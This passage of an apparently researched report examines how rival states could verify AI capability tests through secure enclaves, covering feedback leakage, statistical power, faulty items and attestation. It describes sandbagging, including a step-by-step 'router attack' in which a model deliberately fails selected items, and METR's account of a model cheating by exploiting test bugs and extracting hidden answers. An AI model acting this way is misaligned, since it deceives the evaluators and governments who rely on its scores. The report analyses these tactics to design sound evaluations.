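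Allouah and Duchi's defence, the Frontier Ladder, records a new set of scores only if it beats the best so far by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. It also adds random noise to the comparisons and to the scores it keeps. Its guarantee is strong when there are few criteria. In experiments, they tested only the margin, not the noise. A half-point margin on HELM Capabilities left a false-winner rate of 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced these rates further but could hide real improvements.

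The case against topic scores between two states is stronger than the number of topics suggests. Four topics of 50 items allow 51<sup>4</sup> different results, so one evaluation can carry 22.7 bits, three times as many as an aggregate score. Twelve evaluations can carry 272 bits, and the worst-case error rises to 69 points. If the parties care more about some topics than others, they could agree on weights in advance and have the enclave apply them and release a single verdict. Four separate topic verdicts would carry up to 48 bits a year.

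### Years of reuse did little harm

In practice, developers have reused tests heavily without distorting the results much. Bertran and colleagues report that Recht and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two tests that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the ImageNet models' ranking on new data remarkably consistent with their old ranking.

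The largest study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test and withholds their scores on the rest until the competition ends. The study compared the two scores. In all but five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within about 2 percentage points, although some had received tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting was usually below 1 percentage point.

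The five exceptions are less reassuring for a test with 200 items. One competition had not divided its test at random. In the other four, the test or one of its parts was very small, with 90, 100 or 209 items, or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gaps to these flaws rather than to reuse, and tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 items.

Researchers have several explanations for why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers often respond only to clear improvements and so apply something like the Ladder to themselves. Other work finds that competing models make similar predictions, which makes chance harder to exploit. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can't contain much information about particular test items. In their experiment, a 32-token description was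 usually enough for a new agent to match the original result.

### Why a rival is different

All of these explanations depend on how developers usually behave, so a government that suspects its rival of cheating can't rely on them. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the test examples and told them to maximise their scores by any means, scores on the reused examples were more than 10% better than on fresh ones at 38 of 102 checkpoints. That experiment resembles a leak of the test examples more than a leak of scores, but it shows how much the developer's aim matters. Even deliberate tuning is poorly studied. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of adjusting a model's settings directly on the test set of a widely used benchmark.

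The router attack also works with secret questions, since the model can apply the random rules inside the enclave. Suppose a model passes 57 of 200 items. The tested state submits it once, then submits eleven versions that each deliberately fail a random half of the questions. Using the aggregate scores, it reverses each rule that left more than half of the original passes, then combines all eleven rules by majority vote. By a rough calculation, the resulting version passes about 21 items, compared with about 28 on a fresh test. Threshold verdicts stop this particular attack because every version that fails half the questions scores well under the red line of 40 and gets the same verdict.

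A state that can make its model fail on command could score below the threshold without any feedback by having the model fail more questions. Feedback would help it hide the ability from the test while giving up less of that ability elsewhere. The evidence from Kaggle supports a relaxed rule for a developer acting in good faith, but rivals should design their agreement for the worst case.

### Rules for the running example

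An agreement could combine several rules. The table shows what each would cost with 200 items per test and twelve evaluations a year.

| Rule | New items to write | Effect on comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Bit budget for each set of items | 300 a year with verdicts, 1,200 with aggregate scores | A break whenever the budget runs out |
| Cap on submissions | None | None, but some models may go untested |
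| Random draws from a pool of 2,000 | 2,000 at the start, then replacements | Each score depends partly on the draw |
| Retirement after an "over the line" verdict | Up to 2,400 a year | A break after each such verdict |
| Release at the end of the year, then retirement | 200 a year | One break a year |

To set a bit budget, the testing state first decides how large an error it can accept. If its limit is 15 points, solving the feedback formula for *k* gives

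*k* = (2*Nr*² − ln(2/*β*)) / ln 2 = (2 × 200 × 0.15² − ln 40) / ln 2 ≈ 7.66 bits.

This budget allows seven verdicts before a final test, so one set of items lasts for eight evaluations. It allows only one aggregate score, at 7.65 bits, before the final test, so a set that reports scores would last for two evaluations. Error messages and repeated tests also count towards the budget. The tested state needs a separate budget for what its rival learns about its models, and new items don't reset that budget.

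A cap on submissions should apply to the whole state. Zheng shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when one participant controls several accounts, and a government could similarly pool its companies' results. If six companies each received twelve verdicts on the same items, together they could collect 72 bits, and the worst-case error would rise from 17 points to 37. The cap requires no additional test-writing, but a dangerous model might appear after the state has used up its evaluations for the year.

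A larger pool of test items reduces the effect of feedback. The testing state could submit a digital fingerprint of 2,000 items at the start of the year, and the enclave could draw 200 of them at random after the tested state has locked in its model. Twelve verdicts could then distort the pass rate on the whole pool by at most about 5.5 percentage points, and twelve aggregate scores by at most about 13. Each draw adds its own chance error, so a model that can pass 20% of the pool would typically pass between 34 and 46 of the 200 items. The enclave shouldn't reveal which items it drew, or the testing state could recover per-item scores from aggregate ones. Committing to the pool in advance also stops the testing state from designing new items in response to earlier results.

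The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, letting developers tune on the one just used. Rival states could do this with harmless questions, but a used question about weapons may still be too dangerous to share, and any shared question gives clues about the style of the next set.

Retiring test items at the right time can remove most of the value of feedback. Suppose the testing state replaces all 200 items as soon as one model gets "over the line". The tested state then knows only that every model tested so far on the current set was under the line. Because no other history is possible for a set still in use, the tested state can't use the verdicts to choose between strategies. The worst-case error for any given model returns to 10 points, as if there had been no feedback. However, a hostile state could submit dangerous models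 on purpose to use up its rival's items.

New items also make it harder to tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. To check, the states could run a reference model they both possess on the old and new sets. If it passed 57 old items and 49 new ones, the new set would probably be harder, and the red line might need to move. Releasing both scores would disclose up to 15.3 bits, so the enclave should adjust the red line internally by a rule agreed beforehand. Retiring items or enlarging the pool does not hide the general subject of the test if successive sets cover the same skills.

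Delayed release follows Kaggle's practice of withholding its final scores. If the enclave released all twelve verdicts at the end of the year, the tested state would build every model without feedback, and one set of items would be enough. But a model that crossed the red line in January could stay in use until December. Quarterly release would shorten the wait to three months, but the tested state would have nine verdicts before the last quarter, and the worst-case error would be 16 points instead of 17. An immediate alarm for dangerous models would end the wait but give the tested state feedback on every model, because it could infer from the absence of an alarm that its model had passed.

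## What coarser results cost in statistical power

Coarser results leak less information but reduce statistical power. A threshold verdict works for deciding whether a model has reached the red line, but it is nearly useless for estimating how capable the model is.

The 200 test items are a sample from all the items that the testing state might have drawn, so even an honest model's score depends partly on luck. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a model with true pass rate *p* on *N* independent items, it is

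SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

The model with 57 passes has a measured rate of 28.5%, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, runs from about 23% to 35%. A government that knows only that the model is over the line can rule out, with 95% confidence, only true rates below about 15%. After an "under the line" verdict, it can rule out rates above about 25%. The feedback formula gave 29% for that limit because it uses a looser inequality.

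### How often the verdict is wrong

If items are independent, the chance of exactly *k* passes follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(200, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>200−*k*</sup>,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 200. Adding these chances from 40 to 200 gives the probability of an "over the line" verdict.

| True pass rate | Chance of "over the line" | Chance of a wrong verdict |
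|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 15% | 3% | 3% |
| 18% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 53% | 47% |
| 22% | 78% | 22% |
| 25% | 96% | 4% |
| 30% | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |

A government that received the aggregate score and compared it with 40 would make the same mistakes, but it could also tell a close call, such as 41, from a clear result, such as 120.

Adding test items makes the verdict more reliable unless the model's true score equals the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves this for factories that approve a production process when its measured quality passes a threshold. If the true quality equals the threshold, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. In its data on 880 manufactured dimensions, processes close to the threshold were common. Developers who train models to stay just under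 a red line could make close cases common in AI evaluations too.

### Requiring 95% confidence

The states could require stronger evidence before they treat a model as above the 20% threshold. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 50 or more items, so 50 passes are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is above 20%. The enclave could apply this higher cutoff and still release only one bit.

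With the higher cutoff, the test misses dangerous models more often. A model with a true rate of 25% reaches 50 passes only 53% of the time. With 800 items, the cutoff would be 180 passes, and the same model would reach it about 95% of the time. The table gives the approximate number of items needed for a 95% chance of catching a model, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one that is exactly on the line.

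| True pass rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 200 |
| 25% | 750 |
| 22% | 4,500 |
| 21% | 18,000 |

Halving the distance between a model's score and the pass/fail threshold roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same growth in tests of automated control systems. If a system never fails, about 45 trials are enough to show with 90% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, but the number of trials needed rises quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

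The agreement could also put the burden of proof on the tested state and clear a model only if it passes 30 items or fewer. This rule would restrict more than 99% of models with a true rate of 25%, but also about 45% of models with a true rate of 15%. A third option is to report scores from 31 to 49 as inconclusive, which raises the capacity from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. A model exactly on the line would then get an inconclusive result about nine times in ten.

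### Asking each question more than once

Writing 600 more secret items is expensive, but the enclave can reduce one source of error with the items it already has. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, the error that comes from drawing one set of questions instead of another:

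total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise, which is the random variation in a model's answers to the same item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Compared with one answer per item, two reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

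Wang finds that across many tests, the spread of a model's pass probabilities fits a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. Under that distribution, prediction noise makes up half of the total variance. In the running example, ten answers per item would therefore reduce the standard error at the red line from 2.8 points to about 2.1. If the states required 95% confidence, the chance of catching a model with a true rate of 25% would rise from 53% to about 75%. The enclave would have to generate 4 million tokens instead of 400,000, but the verdict would still be one bit.

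Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to reduce noise. Doing so can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging repeated answers to the same question cannot remove. In one of his examples, it triples the data variance. It can also change the average score, so the parties should agree on the temperature before the test.

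### The information a verdict discards

Fisher information measures how much a result helps in estimating an unknown quantity. It depends on how sharply the probabilities of the possible results change when the unknown quantity changes. Doubling it halves the variance of the best estimate from a large sample. It is a different measure from the bits used to measure leakage.

Kipnis and Duchi (2017), in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, studied what happens when an estimator receives one bit about each measurement instead of the measurement itself. Their later paper, *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019), includes a formula that also applies to verdicts. If chance errors follow a normal distribution and the true value lies *x* standard errors from the threshold, the share of the Fisher information that the bit retains is

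*η*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*)² / (Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))).

Here *φ*(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the area under the curve to the left of *x*. On the line itself, *x* is 0, *φ*(0)² is 1/(2π) and Φ(0) is 1/2, so the share is 2/π, or about 64%.

| Distance from the red line | Share of information kept | Verdicts needed to match one aggregate score |
|---|---|---|
| On the line | 64% | 1.6 |
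| 1 standard error | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 standard errors | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 standard errors | 1.5% | 69 |

The last column assumes many evaluations of one model, each with fresh items. The loss on the line matches a rule from medical research. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender, notes that splitting a continuous scale at its median can reduce power as much as discarding 36% of the data.

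The verdict is therefore most informative about the pass rate when the true rate is near the threshold, which is also where the verdict is most likely to be wrong. Models with true rates of 28.5% and 50% would both almost certainly score above the threshold, so the verdict barely helps to tell them apart.

Kipnis and Duchi avoid most of the loss by moving the threshold. They set it at the current estimate, then move the estimate up if the next measurement is above it and down if it is below. In the long run, this keeps 64% of the information wherever the true value lies. But the agreement would have to let the testing state move the red line, which would also let that state measure the model's ability closely.

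They also show that almost nothing is lost if the sender combines all its measurements before choosing which bits to send. Suppose the enclave tests one model twelve times with fresh items. The total number of passes, from 0 to 2,400, has a capacity of 11.2 bits, slightly less than that of twelve verdicts. It gives the pass rate with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. But nobody learns anything until the last test is done.

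For a single evaluation, score bands are a compromise between limiting disclosure and preserving statistical power. If the enclave reported the score in 20 bands of about ten passes each, the result could carry at most 4.3 bits. Near the red line, it would keep about 79% of the information in the exact score, and that share would hardly change farther from the line.

### Small tests and zero passes

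The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items with known true pass rates. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller evaluations contained it less often. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which can be calculated from only the number of passes and the number of items.

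For 57 passes out of 200, the usual interval and the Wilson interval nearly agree. For 2 passes out of 200, the usual interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible values, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The choice of interval also matters for topic scores, because each topic has few items. A model that passes 5 of the 50 items in a topic has a Wilson interval from about 4% to 21%, so its true pass rate on that topic could be above 20%.

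The usual method fails completely at zero passes. The estimated standard error is then zero, which would mean that the model could never pass any item. The correct calculation starts from the chance that a model with true rate *p* fails all *N* items, (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in a sample, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for side effects that never appeared in a trial. With 200 items, zero passes put the true pass rate below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence. An "under the line" verdict puts it only below 25%, so a state with a harmless model might want the aggregate score released.

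Even a test that finds no harmful responses is weak evidence of safety when a single one would be serious. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on a 313-prompt safety test. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

A reported 0% also has to come with the number of trials and the rounding rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without both, it does not establish zero successes. If the enclave rounded scores to the nearest 5 points, four passes out of 200 would appear as 0%, and the upper limit on the true pass rate would be about 4.5%, instead of the 1.5% for zero passes. All these limits apply only to items like those in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*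 (2026) warns that limits on an AI agent's chance of completing a longer task depend on further assumptions, which audits do not test.

### When the total is enough

Per-item scores can carry 200 bits, but most of those bits are useless for estimating the pass rate. If the items are independent and the model has the same chance *p* of passing each, any list with *k* passes has probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>200−*k*</sup>.

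The order of the passes does not appear in this formula. Once the recipient knows that the model passed 57 items, every list with 57 passes is equally likely, whatever *p* is. Identifying the actual list would take about 168 more bits, and none of them would improve the estimate. Statisticians call the total a sufficient statistic for *p* because it contains all the information in the data about *p*.

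The total is still a sufficient statistic when items differ in difficulty, as long as the testing state draws them independently at random and the recipient doesn't know which are hard, because each item then has the same chance of a pass beforehand. Per-item scores become useful when someone wants to compare models on particular items, account for similarities between items, or check their quality.

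### Comparing two models

Suppose an earlier model passes 40 items and a later one passes 54 of the same items. A government that has only the two totals must treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), or about 4.2 points. The rise of 7 points is less than 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

The lists contain more evidence. Suppose both models passed 29 items, only the earlier model passed 11, and only the later one passed 25. If the models were equally capable, the 36 items on which they differ should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 11 would happen only about 3% of the time. This paired comparison cancels out item difficulty because both models faced the same items.

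Miller gives the general formula:

SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' per-item scores. For two models near the red line, each standard error is 2.8 points. The standard error of their difference is 4.0 points without pairing and 2.8 points with pairing if the correlation is 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change would have to be about 11 points without pairing but only 8 with it.

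A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. When two models have similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that pairing reduces the standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4, and that also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 1 and 2.

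A government with only aggregate scores could use Wang's rule and assume a correlation of 0.5. That assumption is reasonable for the ordinary models the rule describes, which developers trained in similar ways to do well, but it may not hold if a rival trained its model to fail selected items.

The parties can make the comparison without releasing the lists. If they already know the totals of 40 and 54, the only missing number is how many items both models passed. That number can be anything from 0 to 40, so releasing it discloses at most 5.4 more bits. The enclave could also run the statistical test and report only whether the later model is significantly better. In either case, the enclave would have to store the earlier list or run the earlier model again, and the testing state would have to reuse the same items.

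### Related items

The binomial calculation treats 200 items as 200 separate pieces of evidence. If the testing state wrote 40 problems and made five versions of each, a model that solves one version will probably solve the others, and the test contains less evidence than it seems to. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors:

SE<sub>clustered</sub>² = SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (*s*<sub>i,c</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j,c</sub> − *s̄*).

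The sums run over every pair of items *i* and *j* in the same group *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. If the model tends to pass or fail related items together, the added term is positive and the standard error grows.

If the correlation between versions of the same problem were 0.5, the 200 items would provide only as much evidence as 67 independent ones. The standard error at the red line would rise from 2.8 points to 4.9. A model with a true rate of 25% would get the wrong verdict about 16% of the time instead of 4%. Evaluators would need to see about 57 passes instead of 50 to be 95% confident that a model was over the line.

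The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. Other sources of error can also make published standard errors too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate them by 40 to 60%.

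Software such as *evalci* (2026) applies the paired and clustered methods to per-item results. It could run inside an enclave, which would release either a corrected verdict or the score with a rounded standard error. Rounding the standard error to one of eight agreed values would add at most 3 bits to the disclosure. A recipient with only the total can't make the correction, even if it knows which items are related, because the total doesn't show whether the passes came in groups.

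### Item-response models

Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance *p*<sub>i</sub> that a model passes item *i* satisfies

ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)) = *θ* + *β*<sub>i</sub>,

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β*<sub>i</sub> is the easiness of the item. This makes scores on different sets of items comparable, which would help when a testing state retires one set and writes another.

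Under the Rasch model, the total number of passes is still sufficient for estimating ability if the item difficulties are known. A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies *θ* by a weight *a*<sub>i</sub> that measures how well item *i* separates strong models from weak ones. The sufficient statistic is then the weighted total Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this version because an ordinary accuracy score treats all items alike. An enclave could calculate the weighted total, round it, and release the result.

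After calibrating its questions, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) needed only 50 of the 37,682 to reliably estimate a new model's ability. It chose each question based on the model's earlier answers.

Calibrating item difficulties requires per-item scores from many models, and rivals would have scores from only a few to share. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even in open research, the number of available models can be small compared with the number of items. Twelve models a year would be far too few for 200 items. The testing state could avoid asking its rival for scores by calibrating the items on its own models, but the difficulties might not carry over to a model with different strengths.

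Both versions of the theory also assume that a more capable model has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items on a kind of map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of a pass. Two models with the same total can then have different strengths, and a government that wanted to know about the difference would need per-item or topic scores.

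Wang doubts that item-response models suit language models, citing two earlier studies in which they did not work well. If a model's answers vary greatly from one attempt to the next, a single pass or fail is weak evidence about an item's difficulty.

### Faulty items

An item may have a wrong answer key or a broken scoring program, so that even a correct response fails. Suppose 20 of the 200 items are flawed in this way. A model that can pass 25% of sound items would then pass 45 on average instead of 50, and its chance of an incorrect "under the line" verdict would rise from 4% to about 17%. A reader could not detect the flawed items from the verdict or the total.

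Per-item scores from several models can reveal suspicious items. Wang describes a method that looks for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, though he warns that random variation in the answers makes it hard to tell which questions are faulty. A year of evaluations would give the testing state little data for this. If twelve models each had an independent 20% chance of passing every sound item, about 12 of the 180 sound items would have no passes by chance alone. Together with the 20 faulty items, the testing state would see about 32 items that no model had passed, and it couldn't tell from the scores which were faulty. It would do better to check its items on its own models before the first evaluation, when it can repeat each item as often as it likes and read every response.

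## What each side can believe from a coarse result

A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't fix other causes of a wrong verdict. The model may be sandbagging, or poor instructions or too little computing power may keep its score below what it could achieve. The tested state may have loaded a weaker model than the one it uses, or the scoring program may mark correct answers wrong. Each fault can produce an "under the line" verdict that looks exactly like a correct one.

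### How doubt weakens a verdict

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Let *D* be the claim that the model's true pass rate reaches the red line, and let *U* be an "under the line" verdict. Then

P(*D*|*U*) = P(*U*|*D*) × P(*D*) / (P(*U*|*D*) × P(*D*) + P(*U*|not *D*) × P(not *D*)).

Suppose the testing state starts with a 30% probability that the model is over the line, and the test gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time for models on either side. An "under the line" verdict lowers the probability to

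0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.03/0.66 ≈ 4.5%.

Now add a 20% chance of a fault that produces "under the line" whatever the truth. A model over the line then gets that verdict with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and a model under the line gets it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The verdict lowers the probability only to

0.28 × 0.3 / (0.28 × 0.3 + 0.92 × 0.7) = 0.084/0.728 ≈ 11.5%.

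The enclave has released the same single bit, but the testing state now has two and a half times as much doubt. The mutual information between the verdict and whether the model is above the threshold is now 0.31 bits instead of 0.46.

| Chance of a fault | Probability of "over" after an "under" verdict, 10% error rates | The same, with no other errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
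| 10% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 19.9% | 17.6% |

The last column shows the best that a larger test could achieve. With a 20% chance of a fault, no number of items brings the probability below 7.9%. Repeating the test doesn't help much either if the same fault would affect both runs. A second "under the line" verdict then lowers the probability only from 11.5% to 9.5%, compared with a drop from 4.5% to 0.5% with no chance of a fault.

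An "over the line" verdict raises the probability from 30% to 79% with or without the 20% doubt, because these faults never produce that verdict. The doubt therefore weakens only the verdict that the tested state wants its rival to believe.

The testing state could not tell from an aggregate score whether a model underperformed deliberately, because a model that can pass only 12 items gets the same score as one that can pass more but chooses to pass 12. The state needs evidence about what happened during the test, which even a more detailed score may not contain.

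### Contesting an adverse verdict

The tested state, by contrast, may doubt an "over the line" verdict. Suppose its own tests lead it to believe there is only a 5% chance that its model is over the line. An "over the line" verdict from a working test with 10% error rates would raise this to 32%. But suppose the tested state also believes there is a 20% chance that its rival's test is faulty and returns "over the line" for any model, perhaps because the scoring program accepts wrong answers. The verdict then raises the chance that the model is over the line to only 15%, and the chance that the test was faulty to 64%.

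A verdict, like the green or red light in an arms inspection, contains no data that the losing party could check. That party would naturally ask to see the test items, but the format is designed to keep them hidden.

One state has already tested a rival's model on questions the rival could not see. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, it appeared only about two months behind. DeepSeek's technical report put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

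CAISI used nine tests that it had committed to in advance, two of which were not public. One of those two, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite programs in a different programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek can't inspect the PortBench tasks, so it can't tell whether its model scored lower because it is weaker or because the tasks were unfair to it.

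But CAISI published details that a threshold verdict would have omitted, and these were enough for DeepSeek to raise specific objections. It gave a score for each test and listed the American models it had compared. It noted that its scores on one public programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the token limit. It also disclosed that it had estimated DeepSeek's 32% score on a hacking test from a subset of the questions.

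### Cheating that changed a score

Before these disputes, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that aggregate metrics and a lack of access to results limit understanding. They called for instance-level reporting, in which evaluators publish the result on every item. Two cases from 2026 support their argument.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a whole day.

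METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted secret source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

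| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

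If an agreement had set a red line at 24 hours, the model would have been under it by METR's usual scoring rule and over it by the other two. A government that received only the verdict would not have known that it depended on the choice of scoring rule. METR had access to much more than scores, including the model's raw reasoning.

Even METR's readers have to take something on trust, because OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR made no changes to its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In an enclave, the agreed program would release the result without either side's permission.

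### Tests with broken items

The second case concerns the items in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test built from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older test. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

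The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the scoring tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. They found four kinds of flaw:

- Some tests demanded details that the instructions had not mentioned, so they rejected working solutions.
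- Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced.
- Some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed.
- Some instructions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Three of these flaws mainly lower a model's score, but tests that check too little raise it. The engineers chose such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. At that rate, about 19 of the 200 items in the running example could give undeserved passes, almost half of the 40 passes needed to reach the red line.

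The headline score also implied that models were passing broken tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some models may have done this by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

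Because the tasks were public, outsiders could also look for faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post adds that the test's maintainers never replied to the complaint.

Secret tests can have just as many errors, but only their owners can find them. The research organisation Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems now in its mathematics test, FrontierMath. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, which together made up 42% of the test.

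Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Scores would be expected to rise if the old answer keys had marked correct answers wrong, though newer models may account for part of the increase. The original needed correcting even though mathematicians had vetted its problems and Epoch AI had good reason to want them right. A state would have less reason to trust test items that its rival wrote in secret.

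### Proving which model and code ran

The easiest facts to check are which model, code and test items were used. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tie all three to one result.

1. After remote attestation, the model's owner and the auditor send in the encrypted model, test code and items.
2. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area, so that faulty or malicious code can't alter its other records.
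3. The test code produces a single aggregated result. The enclave signs a statement that links this result to the digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the items.
4. The statement goes into a public log. Anyone who later uses the model through an enclave can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The last step catches a state that submits a weak model for testing but deploys a strong one. It works only if the deployed model also runs in an enclave that outsiders can check, and a government might refuse to allow that for its military models.

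The prototype used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Running the model cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens on an ordinary graphics chip, $2.61 on a general-purpose processor, and $5.80 on the same kind of processor inside an enclave. Switching to the general-purpose processor multiplied the cost by 21.7, and adding the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2, for a total increase of about 48-fold. At the enclave's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, the 400,000 tokens in the running example would take two and a half days, compared with 33 minutes on the graphics chip.

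Most of the overhead came from the processor, and newer enclaves can use graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect total overhead as low as fivefold. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which running models in enclaves added less than 7% overhead.

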